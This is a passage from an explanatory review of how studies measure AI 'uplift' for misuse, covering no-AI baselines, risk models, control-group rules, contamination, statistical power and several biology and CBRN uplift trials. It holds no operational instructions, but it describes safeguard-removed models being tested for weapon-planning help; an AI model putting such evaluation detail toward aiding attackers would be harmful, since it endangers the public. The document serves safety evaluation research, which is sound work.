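The disinformation study showed that AI makes content cheaper to produce. Kapoor and colleagues objected that distributing content, which includes maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation, probably costs more than producing it, as in the propagandist's case above. The one complete study, on child sexual abuse material, found that, as a starting point, realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined. It also traced most of the computer-generated material to one family of open models.

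Six of the seven studies identified their threat clearly. Their shortcomings were mostly in assessing what would happen without open models. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete assessment does not necessarily make a study flawed, and they did not require studies to have attempted a comparison. The ratings are their own judgements, and some of the researchers worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The sample has only one study for each kind of misuse, so "six of seven" is a poor guide to the whole literature.

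A study that never made the comparison can't show whether there is marginal risk, so "no evidence of marginal risk" doesn't mean "no marginal risk". Raman and colleagues, who cite the framework with approval, add that a large existing risk doesn't justify carelessness about a new one.

### The cheapest, most effective and most likely alternatives

"What would the attacker do otherwise?" can have three different answers for the same person. Take another invented fraudster, who could attempt a crime in any of these ways:

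| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own effort with web search | $800 | 10% | $8,000 |
| Ready-made service | $1,000 | 20% | $5,000 |
| Hired specialist | $6,000 | 60% | $10,000 |
| The new model | $900 | 30% | $3,000 |

Of the three alternatives to the model, the ready-made service is the cheapest per success and the specialist is the most effective. But if the fraudster has never heard of the service and wouldn't trust a stranger with the plan, then without the model they would most likely use a search engine, which is neither cheap nor effective.

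The model's uplift is therefore 20 percentage points over what this person would really do, and 10 over the cheapest alternative.

Attackers sometimes pass over the cheapest option even when they know about it. Switching can mean learning a new tool or finding new partners, and a criminal whose routine works may not bother. Some cheap options, like the $1-a-month voice-cloning service in India, increase the chance of arrest. An older AI model, even a free one, isn't a real alternative if it can't do the job or the attacker can't get it running.

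Attackers' habits also change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which was known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. A baseline built on the group's past attacks would overstate how often it encrypts data.

The difference between the cheapest and the most likely alternative is especially important for chatbots, because they can tell people about options they didn't know they had. Suppose a chatbot only tells the fraudster that the ready-made service exists, and this raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%. An analyst who uses the most likely alternative as the baseline will find that the chatbot doubled the chance of success, while one who uses the cheapest will find no uplift, because the service was already available.

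The most likely alternative is the right baseline for predicting how much harm a model will cause, because it is what attackers would have done without the model. It is also the hardest to establish, so a developer can lower the estimate by assuming that attackers are shrewd and well connected, and a critic can raise it by assuming that they are clueless. Outsiders can check the cheapest alternative more easily, since it depends mainly on what is available and at what price. The most effective alternative matters most for attackers who have plenty of money and only one chance. Where the three differ, an estimate should give at least the most likely and the cheapest, with the reason for thinking that attackers would not choose the cheapest.

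### No-AI baselines in quantitative risk models

Risk modellers try to put numbers on what attackers would have done. Murray and colleagues calculate the yearly harm from one kind of misuse by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers who have a model of a given ability. The difference is the marginal risk. Suppose 200 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The baseline is then $4 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 8 and the success rate to 5%, expected harm doubles to $8 million and the marginal risk is $4 million. If the true success rate without AI was 3%, however, the baseline was only $3 million and the marginal risk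 is $5 million. An error of one percentage point in the baseline has changed the answer by a quarter, although nothing about the AI is different. (These numbers are invented too.)

The models can also include alternative routes. Suppose attackers can get past an obstacle in two independent ways, one with a 50% chance of working and the other with a 20% chance. If they can try both, they get through 60% of the time. AI that doubles the weaker chance to 40% raises this to 70%, a gain of 10 percentage points instead of the 20 that a study of that route alone would find. If attackers must commit to one route, they will choose the 50% one with or without AI, and the gain is zero. But modellers can include only routes they have thought of. Murray and colleagues sometimes prefer to ask experts a broad question, such as whether a state would get in at all, because experts can allow for methods that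 a detailed model leaves out.

The baseline figures come from base rates (how often something has happened in the past), records of particular incidents, and expert judgement. For the nine cyber scenarios, the team drew on news reports, government agencies, police and security companies. One expert then reviewed each baseline, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

Much of this data covered the previous two or three years, which the team describe as a period before attackers widely adopted AI. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three years before the report, so most of the "no-AI" data probably comes from a time when chatbots were already available. The team assume that any AI attackers had then gave them negligible help. They support this with benchmark scores, such as GPT-4o solving only 12.5% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark in May 2024. These scores make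 large effects unlikely, but they are weak evidence about simpler help, such as writing phishing emails. If attackers were already benefiting from AI, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low.

Murray and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether expert review catches bad estimates. They took a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and cut a third from 90% to 25%. They rewrote the reasons to match and sent the result to one of their reviewers. The reviewer called the two raised probabilities a little high, and did not expect the third step to be much of an obstacle to attackers. Following any of these comments would move the estimate back towards the original figure, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

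This evidence is encouraging but thin. There was only one reviewer, and the team had warned them that the scenario might contain falsified values. Someone looking for errors will find more of them. For the figure changed from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested about 60%, which is closer to the original, but the false number may still have pulled the answer upwards. The companion report acknowledges this danger, known as anchoring, and suggests having several experts build their own baselines and then look for agreement. Spotting a false figure also doesn't prove that the original was right. The original 50% came with a range of 20% to 90% and a note that the source material was weak.

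Better data may not exist. Attackers publish little, and what they reveal is mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed. There is no record of a kind of attack that has never happened. The companion report's example is amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant, where the baseline number of attempts is zero. Multiplying that baseline by any factor still gives zero, so the modellers would have to estimate the number of AI-assisted attempts directly.

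Even a good baseline helps only if the people estimating uplift pay attention to it. In the one scenario where human experts estimated AI's effect, one of the nine gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored it. For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, and in two of those the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI. The generated explanations were that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That could happen at first, but attackers who found the tools unhelpful could go back to their old methods, so a lasting fall is hard to believe. The team call all their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

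*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single baseline for all cybercrime, estimated at $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 as a lower bound. If AI increased cybercrime by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year on the central estimate, $1 billion at the bottom of the range, and $166 million on the FBI's figure.

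California's SB 53 uses $1 billion of damage as one threshold for catastrophe, so the choice of baseline could determine whether a model appears to cross it. Anterola and colleagues warn that the comparison is rough, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their baseline is a yearly total that includes spending on defence. They call it a no-AI baseline, but it is based partly on surveys of actual victims, whose losses would include those from any crimes already committed with AI's help.

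Companies' own rules often leave out the baseline. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers and found that only Google DeepMind's specified a counterfactual, a world "without generative AI". OpenAI's two thresholds described what a model can do but stated no comparison, and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

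## Designing the control group and reporting the difference

Once researchers have chosen a baseline, they have to turn it into rules for the control group. "A novice with ordinary internet access" doesn't specify whether participants may post questions on a forum, call a friend with a science degree, or read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. Each decision affects how many people in the control group succeed, and each extra success lowers the measured uplift.

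### Rules for the control group

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for each group in unusual detail. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other ordinary sites on laptops supplied by the study. The researchers blocked AI models on the laptops and the network. Participants could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and they had no email or messaging. Everybody received goals without instructions for reaching them. The AI group had access to the same sites, plus models from three leading developers.

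These rules describe an attacker who works alone and has no one to ask for help. A study of a different attacker would need different rules, and most choices of rules shift the result in a predictable direction.

| Choice | Usual effect on measured uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more sites and software | Lowers it | The control group has better substitutes for the model |
| Block AI summaries in search results | Raises it | The control group loses some AI help |
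| Allow human help | Lowers it | A person can answer questions the AI group would put to the model |
| Pay more for success | Lowers it | People without AI keep going when they get stuck |
| Supply instructions or a reading list | Lowers it | Both groups receive something the model would have provided |
| Allow more time | Either | The control group may catch up, or only the AI group may finish |

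AI summaries complicate the design of a control group because researchers can't easily remove AI from the web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, cites Anthropic's attempt to define a control group by "2023 level online resources". It notes that search engines now have AI built in and that AI has written some of the pages people find. Blocking particular search engines or sites may also remove ordinary results that anyone could have found in 2023. The control group would then have less information than the baseline it is supposed to represent, and the study would overestimate uplift.

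How a study's length affects the measured uplift depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that 5% of the control group and 25% of the AI group have succeeded after one week, and 40% and 45% after eight weeks. The measured uplift would be 20 percentage points in a one-week study and 5 in an eight-week study. On a harder task, both groups might have no successes after one week, and the 20-point gap might appear only after eight. The right length is the time a real attacker would be willing to spend, which may be far longer than any study can feasibly run.

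Pay matters because the people of most concern are highly motivated, and a student on a flat hourly rate may not be. McCaslin and colleagues suggest matching base pay to participants' skills and adding bonuses for milestones. They warn that a poorly motivated human sample can produce an artificially low baseline and so overstate a model's risk. Their warning is about people who take the same tests as a model, but it applies just as well to a control group that gives up early. Low pay also discourages the AI group, though probably less if the model makes the work easier to continue.

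Some differences between the groups are unrelated to the model's abilities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics, advises researchers to give both groups the same interface apart from the AI. If only the AI group gets training, the result combines the effect of the model with the effect of the training, which may include useful facts about the task. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone four hours of training in AI use before assigning them to groups.

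Researchers can hide from whoever marks the work which group each participant was in, but it is much harder to hide this from the participants. Some who know they have been denied AI will work harder to prove that they don't need it, which lowers the measured uplift. Others will lose heart, which raises it.

### What the people who run these studies recommend

Most published uplift studies give much less detail about their rules. Paskov and colleagues therefore interviewed researchers in July and August 2025. They approached 53 specialists and spoke to 16, only one of whom worked for an AI company. Together, the interviewees discussed 16 studies. Seven concerned worst-case misuse, and three were unlikely to be published. One interviewee complained that company reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

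The distinction described earlier between a control condition and a baseline came out of these conversations. One interviewee gave the example of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers who work without Copilot still have older line-completion tools, some of which people once called AI too. "Without AI" therefore doesn't define a control condition until someone lists what the control group has instead.

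The interviewees wanted the field to agree on some conventions:

- A study should name the tool or way of working that the AI replaces.
- Where possible, studies of common settings should share a standard bundle of baseline and control condition.
- Both choices should match the decision that the result will inform.

The second proposal would make studies easier to compare, but it could conflict with the third, because different decisions need different comparisons. Bundles would also go out of date, and updating them risks what one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If the reference point rises a little each year, every comparison may look harmless while the absolute level of ability climbs.

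### Control groups that use AI

Nearly everyone in an uplift study's control group has a chatbot on their phone, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected cheating to be "much more salient" in uplift studies for this reason. The researchers call direct use of forbidden AI "contamination" and distinguish it from "spillover", in which AI help arrives indirectly, for example when a participant passes on a tip from someone in the AI group.

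Contamination makes a model look less useful than it is. If AI helps everybody equally, the dilution is easy to calculate:

measured uplift = true uplift × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose the true uplift is 20 points, everyone in the AI group uses the model, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses one just as good. The measured uplift will be 20 × (1 − 0.2) = 16 points. If a tenth of the AI group also doesn't use the model, it will be 14. Researchers who know both shares can work back to the true uplift, but they seldom know the control group's share well. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, which could count only people who admitted using AI, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

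The interviewees suggested precautions including restricted laptops, blocked sites, separate schedules for the two groups and monitoring. Some proposed an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to cheating without losing their pay. Researchers could then exclude the cheaters' data, but if they were the most determined members of the control group, removing them would leave a weaker group and make the uplift look too large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing everyone by the group to which they were assigned, whatever they did afterwards, and then checking how much the estimate changes when the analysis accounts for rule-breaking.

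Bonuses make participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat by using a chatbot. Long studies in natural settings resemble real use, but give the control group more chances to cheat. A short study in a supervised room makes cheating harder, but covers only what people can do in an afternoon.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if the researchers disclose them. STREAM has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models. When a report compares a model with people, STREAM calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, the time and resources they had, and their results with a measure of uncertainty. For full marks, the report must also describe the incentives and state how long participants actually spent.

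The first version of STREAM formally covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the model itself. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checked recent company reports against the standard, accordingly left out uplift studies. A company can therefore do well on STREAM without explaining what its control group was allowed to use. An appendix by McCaslin and colleagues does offer preliminary advice on uplift studies. It asks researchers to describe:

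- how they chose the task and the participants
- what AI experience and training the participants had
- which models the AI group used, and whether their safeguards were on
- what the researchers did about cheating, and any notable cases of it

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence with blanks for the population, task, type of AI access, effect, comparison and period. For an invented study with 100 people in each group, the completed sentence might read: "Among novices attempting this task over four weeks, access to the model as well as web search raised the completion rate from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 33), compared with web search alone; other people, tasks and models need further evidence." The confidence interval is the range of true uplifts reasonably compatible with the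 data. A claim that doesn't fit this template probably goes beyond what the study found.

### Ratio or difference

The same result can sound dramatic or trivial depending on the arithmetic. Consider two invented tasks:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 1% | 50% |
| Success with the model | 3% | 70% |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 2 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
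| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 20 | 200 |

For the same number of attempts, the model causes ten times as many extra successes on task B as on task A. The relative increase is larger on task A, where the model triples the chance of success.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue for stating increases in risk in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If, for illustration, heart attacks kill a million people a year and shark attacks kill ten, the first rise means 50,000 more deaths a year and the second means one more every two years. A limit of "no more than a 5% increase" would allow both. Their example of a risk threshold uses percentage points to limit how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

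This argument is convincing for decisions about harm, but the ratio is still useful for applying a study's result to real attacks. Suppose the volunteers on task B had good equipment and few distractions, and that real attackers without the model succeed only 1% of the time. Adding the study's 20 points would predict a 21% success rate with the model, which is hard to believe. Multiplying by 1.4 would predict 1.4%, which is plausible. The ratio can fail too, since tripling a 50% success rate would give 150%. Nobody can know in advance whether the difference or the ratio will stay the same outside the study, so a report should give each group's success rate so that readers can calculate both.

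Odds ratios, which are common in statistical papers, are easy to misread as ratios of success rates. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so on task B they rise from 1 (50 ÷ 50) to 2.33 (70 ÷ 30). The odds ratio is therefore 2.33, but people are only 1.4 times as likely to succeed (70 ÷ 50). On task A, the odds ratio is about 3.1, close to the ratio of success rates, because success is rare.

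Even a difference in percentage points does not measure how bad each success is. Two extra points on a task that could kill thousands may matter more than twenty on petty fraud. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold must specify the period in which the harm occurs and the baseline from which the increase starts. They found it unclear whether that baseline should include current AI systems.

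### Floors, ceilings and small samples

A study can find no uplift because its task was too hard. If hardly anyone in either group succeeds, any advantage from the model is hard to detect. Something like this happened in Hong and colleagues' study, where only 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the control group completed the main sequence of tasks. Even if none of 50 people with AI succeed, their true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

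One remedy is to measure partial progress, such as how many steps each person finishes. Hong and colleagues set milestones in advance and later divided the work into finer steps, which revealed differences that did not appear in the final results. But progress on early steps is weaker evidence about misuse, because someone who always fails at the last step does no harm. Partial progress matters most if the people who get further would finish with more time or a better model.

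A task can be too easy to show uplift. If 95% of the control group succeed, the measured uplift can't exceed 5 percentage points. Experts often hit this ceiling on tasks that novices find difficult, so finding no uplift for experts doesn't show that novices gain nothing. Using a harder task, or measuring speed or cost, may reveal a difference.

A study with a small sample can also miss a real effect. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if, when AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. A study's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant gap when there is a real effect of a given size. To reach the usual target of 80% power, a study would need about 90 people in each group to detect the rise from 50% to 70%, and about 770 in each for the rise from 1% to 3%.

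Few studies are that big. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With those participants split into two equal groups, it would detect the first rise a little more than half the time and the second hardly ever. A typical study is therefore least informative about the rare, catastrophic attacks that worry people most.

"No significant difference" often means only that the study was inconclusive. Suppose 50 of 100 people succeed without AI and 52 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to 16 points, so the data are compatible with a large uplift. To show that uplift is negligible, researchers should decide beforehand how much uplift would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 5 points, they would need more than 2,000 people in each group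 to have much chance of showing this when the true uplift was 2 points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a moderate effect. That figure assumes the strict test the paper recommends for new claims, which requires a result that luck would produce less than 0.5% of the time. Under the usual 5% test, the chance is about a third. Guarding against false alarms is sensible when the claim is that AI raises productivity. In misuse research, missing a danger may be the worse mistake, and a stricter test makes it more likely. The guidelines partly address this by asking researchers to treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree and to report the effect size with its interval.

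Even a large study with a narrow interval measures uplift only on the pathway to harm that it tested. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

### When both groups succeed

Suppose a study avoids all these problems and its task closely resembles a real attack. If 80% of the control group and 85% of the AI group succeed, the uplift is 5 percentage points, and a company could reasonably conclude that its model adds little. But the result also means that four in five ordinary people with a web browser can do something dangerous.

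If 100 people attempt the attack with the model and 85 succeed, but 80 would have succeeded without it, taking the model away would prevent 5 of the 85 successes, or about 6%. On task A, where the model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, taking it away would prevent two-thirds of the successes. When both groups do well, most of the protection has to come from measures that work against attackers with or without AI, such as repairing vulnerable software or controlling access to materials. The researchers should also warn whoever is responsible for those measures, perhaps privately, since publishing the result could reveal how easy the attack is.

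Before concluding that the model adds little, evaluators should check whether the control group really worked without AI and whether the task left out the difficult part of the attack. They should also consider more than the success rate, since a model that saves time can increase both the number of attempts and the number of attackers. A study that recruits all its participants and pays them to try can't detect how many more people would choose to attempt an attack because of the model.

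## Biology studies and their baselines

In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about biological threats and received information that could serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes. As Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have found as much with a search engine. Later researchers added control groups, and their results have ranged from no detectable uplift to a reported fourfold gain.

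### The first controlled trials

RAND asked 15 teams playing attackers (red-team cells) to plan a biological attack, and randomly assigned each team to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, where significance usually requires less than 0.05). The models dated from summer 2023, and 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

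For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. It compared participants who had only the internet with participants who also had a research version of GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

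In May 2025, Anthropic reported a very different result for Claude Opus 4. People with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write the plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

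Models had improved a great deal since RAND's trial, but the studies also differed in other ways. Some of RAND's teams had run into refusals, which Anthropic's participants did not face. A rubric that gives marks for each part of a plan may also pick up improvements that a judgement of overall viability misses, because a plan that goes from five fatal flaws to three is still unviable. Anthropic had also limited its control group to the online resources of 2023. The 2.53 therefore compares Opus 4 with the web of that year, and includes any help that people could already get from older chatbots by 2025.

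Anthropic says it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would uplift people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds. Failing to rule out uplift takes much less evidence than demonstrating it, and a company would be unlikely to demonstrate it with eight to ten people per group.

### Two studies, eight days apart

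Two studies published within eight days of each other in February 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the web. One came from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and the other from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Task | Hands-on laboratory work | Questions, design problems and coding |
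| Time allowed | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Control condition | Web without AI | Web without AI |
| Outcome | Share of people who completed the core workflow | Accuracy of answers |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

As noted earlier, the Active Site study barred its control group from posting on forums or messaging. In it, Hong and colleagues gave participants a core sequence of three stages: cell culture, DNA assembly and the production of a virus not known to cause disease. Together these stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

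The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% is one person. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it is weak evidence in either direction. The results for individual stages were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. However, leaving out people who quit can make the groups less alike.

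Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) From the same model, they estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which makes it less convincing than a test planned in advance. But it fits with another finding, that for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

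Experts and experienced forecasters had expected much higher success rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The researchers had planned the study around rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. All of them overestimated how far novices would get even without AI, although the internet group found cell culture easier than the researchers had anticipated. Quantitative risk models often rely on experts to estimate this kind of no-AI success rate, and here the experts' estimate was nearly twice the actual rate.

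Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A study that compared AI with no tools at all would therefore have credited the models with much that people can learn from free videos. The ranking slightly understates how useful AI was, though, because the AI group could switch between models from three companies, and a person who found all of them fairly useful might still rank each one below YouTube. Between weeks two and eight, the people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

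Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the other study in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" knowledge is useful for both good and harm.) Ten people without technical backgrounds alternated between AI and plain web search from one task to the next. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI.

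Zhang and colleagues report that the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high. This is still a large effect, and the AI group did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices with AI averaged 27.7%, the experts 22.2% and the novices without AI 5.1%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison bears on whether a chatbot can replace a knowledgeable friend, at least for answering questions, but it does not show that a novice with AI can match an expert who also has it.

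### Why the answers differ

Both studies gave people access to several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Opus 4 also more than doubled scores in Anthropic's planning trial.

The tasks explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants could submit the model's answer as their own, yet they often did worse than the model alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% unaided and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. Much of the uplift on such tests comes from being allowed to pass on the model's answers, and many novices got less than the full benefit because they overruled the model or asked it poorly. Laboratory work also requires someone to find the right equipment, carry out the instructions and notice when something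 has gone wrong. *From Protocol to Pipette*, a March 2026 commentary, considers the two studies together and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

The outcome measure also affects whether a study can detect uplift. Active Site's main result counted only people who completed all three stages. Suppose novices pass each stage 40% of the time without AI and 50% with it, and the stages are independent. The chance of passing all three is then 6.4% without AI and 12.5% with it. AI has nearly doubled the completion rate, but in groups of 77 that is about 5 people against 10, a gap that chance can easily produce. A study that scores hundreds of separate answers is much more likely to detect an effect of the same size.

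The control conditions look identical in the table, but the web was worth much more in one study than in the other. A video can show someone a laboratory technique, while a difficult virology question may have no answer that a novice can find. Zhang and colleagues saw this in the scores over time. The AI group generally improved as it worked, and the control group barely moved, so more hours of searching would probably not have closed the gap. (Most of the people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. That gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep searching.)

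The exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology problem on which the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given both groups the key published paper. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this meant that participants had to read the right source but not search for it. It also removed one of the main ways a model could have helped. The models did not receive the paper, so they had to find suitable literature on their own. The test had other problems, including some refusals and a section of the instructions that the researchers accidentally left out.

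This control group is the right one for an attacker who already has the paper, and for that attacker the uplift is about zero. For someone who would never have found the paper, the relevant comparison is a control group without it. The result is therefore not a design mistake, but it also doesn't show that the model is useless for such problems. An analyst who wants to use the result has to decide which attacker is more realistic, and a future study could include both control groups.

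### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many readers took Active Site's result as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, protects against misuse. If the novices failed because they lacked this knowledge, better chatbots might not help them much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation by going back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly stage, which starts with a design decision that people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as getting an essential part of this decision right, but many of them had hedged by requesting several options, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that just 29 people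 used a workable design in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

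This seems right, though 41% may be too high. The people who chose a workable design may also have been more careful in the lab, in which case the others would have done worse even with good advice. Better designs would also raise the completion rate for the whole workflow only to the extent that participants could complete the other stages. Uplift also depends on the internet group, whose members had to choose a design without a model. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

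SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also attacks the idea of tacit knowledge more directly. It argues that people use the term for everything from basic manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, to the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years, and that critics wrongly treat this whole range as a single high barrier. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, it cites the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an international biology competition, each year.

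Active Site's results partly support this argument. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher. But students in competitions usually have teachers, and only 5 of the 76 in the internet group completed all three stages. Also, if novices can learn a skill from free videos in a few weeks, then the no-AI baseline for that skill is high and a chatbot can add little. Jia and colleagues' argument is therefore a better reason to worry about the absolute risk than about the marginal risk of any one model.

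### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory trial had suggested the opposite. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. They had about three days to carry out a common, harmless research procedure.

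On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have a lead at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The control group's final total is unclear because Romero-Severson and colleagues report three successes out of five but describe only two, one on each attempt.

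Another weakness of the comparison, which the team acknowledge, is that an expert offered help whenever participants got stuck. This probably made the uplift look smaller. The observers' notes may be more useful than the scores. When the team tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

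Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. If a task is too easy, they suggest making it harder, for instance by limiting the time or supplying incomplete materials. This would make uplift easier to detect, but a real attacker can usually take another week or order what is missing. The more a study limits its control group in ways that would not limit a real attacker, the less its uplift figure applies to that attacker.

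### Making a plan and improving one

Amazon's study, published in July 2026, is the largest of those described here, with 527 participants. Gupta and colleagues used it to test a model before release in all four CBRN fields. The participants wrote plans, which nobody carried out, and experts marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. The control condition was an ordinary search engine. There were three groups:

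- people who planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second
- people who planned without the model and then stopped
- people who had the model from the start and then stopped

The researchers used these groups to make two comparisons. To measure "generative uplift", the model's contribution to creating a plan from nothing, they compared the people who had the model from the start with everyone who planned without it. To measure "revisionist uplift", the model's contribution to improving an existing plan, they compared the first group's revised plans with its original ones.

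Amazon's safety framework sets its limit at "material" uplift. This study counted uplift as material if, on at least one measure, the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale in both comparisons. By that definition, the model provided material uplift in the radiological field but not in the biological, chemical or nuclear fields. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

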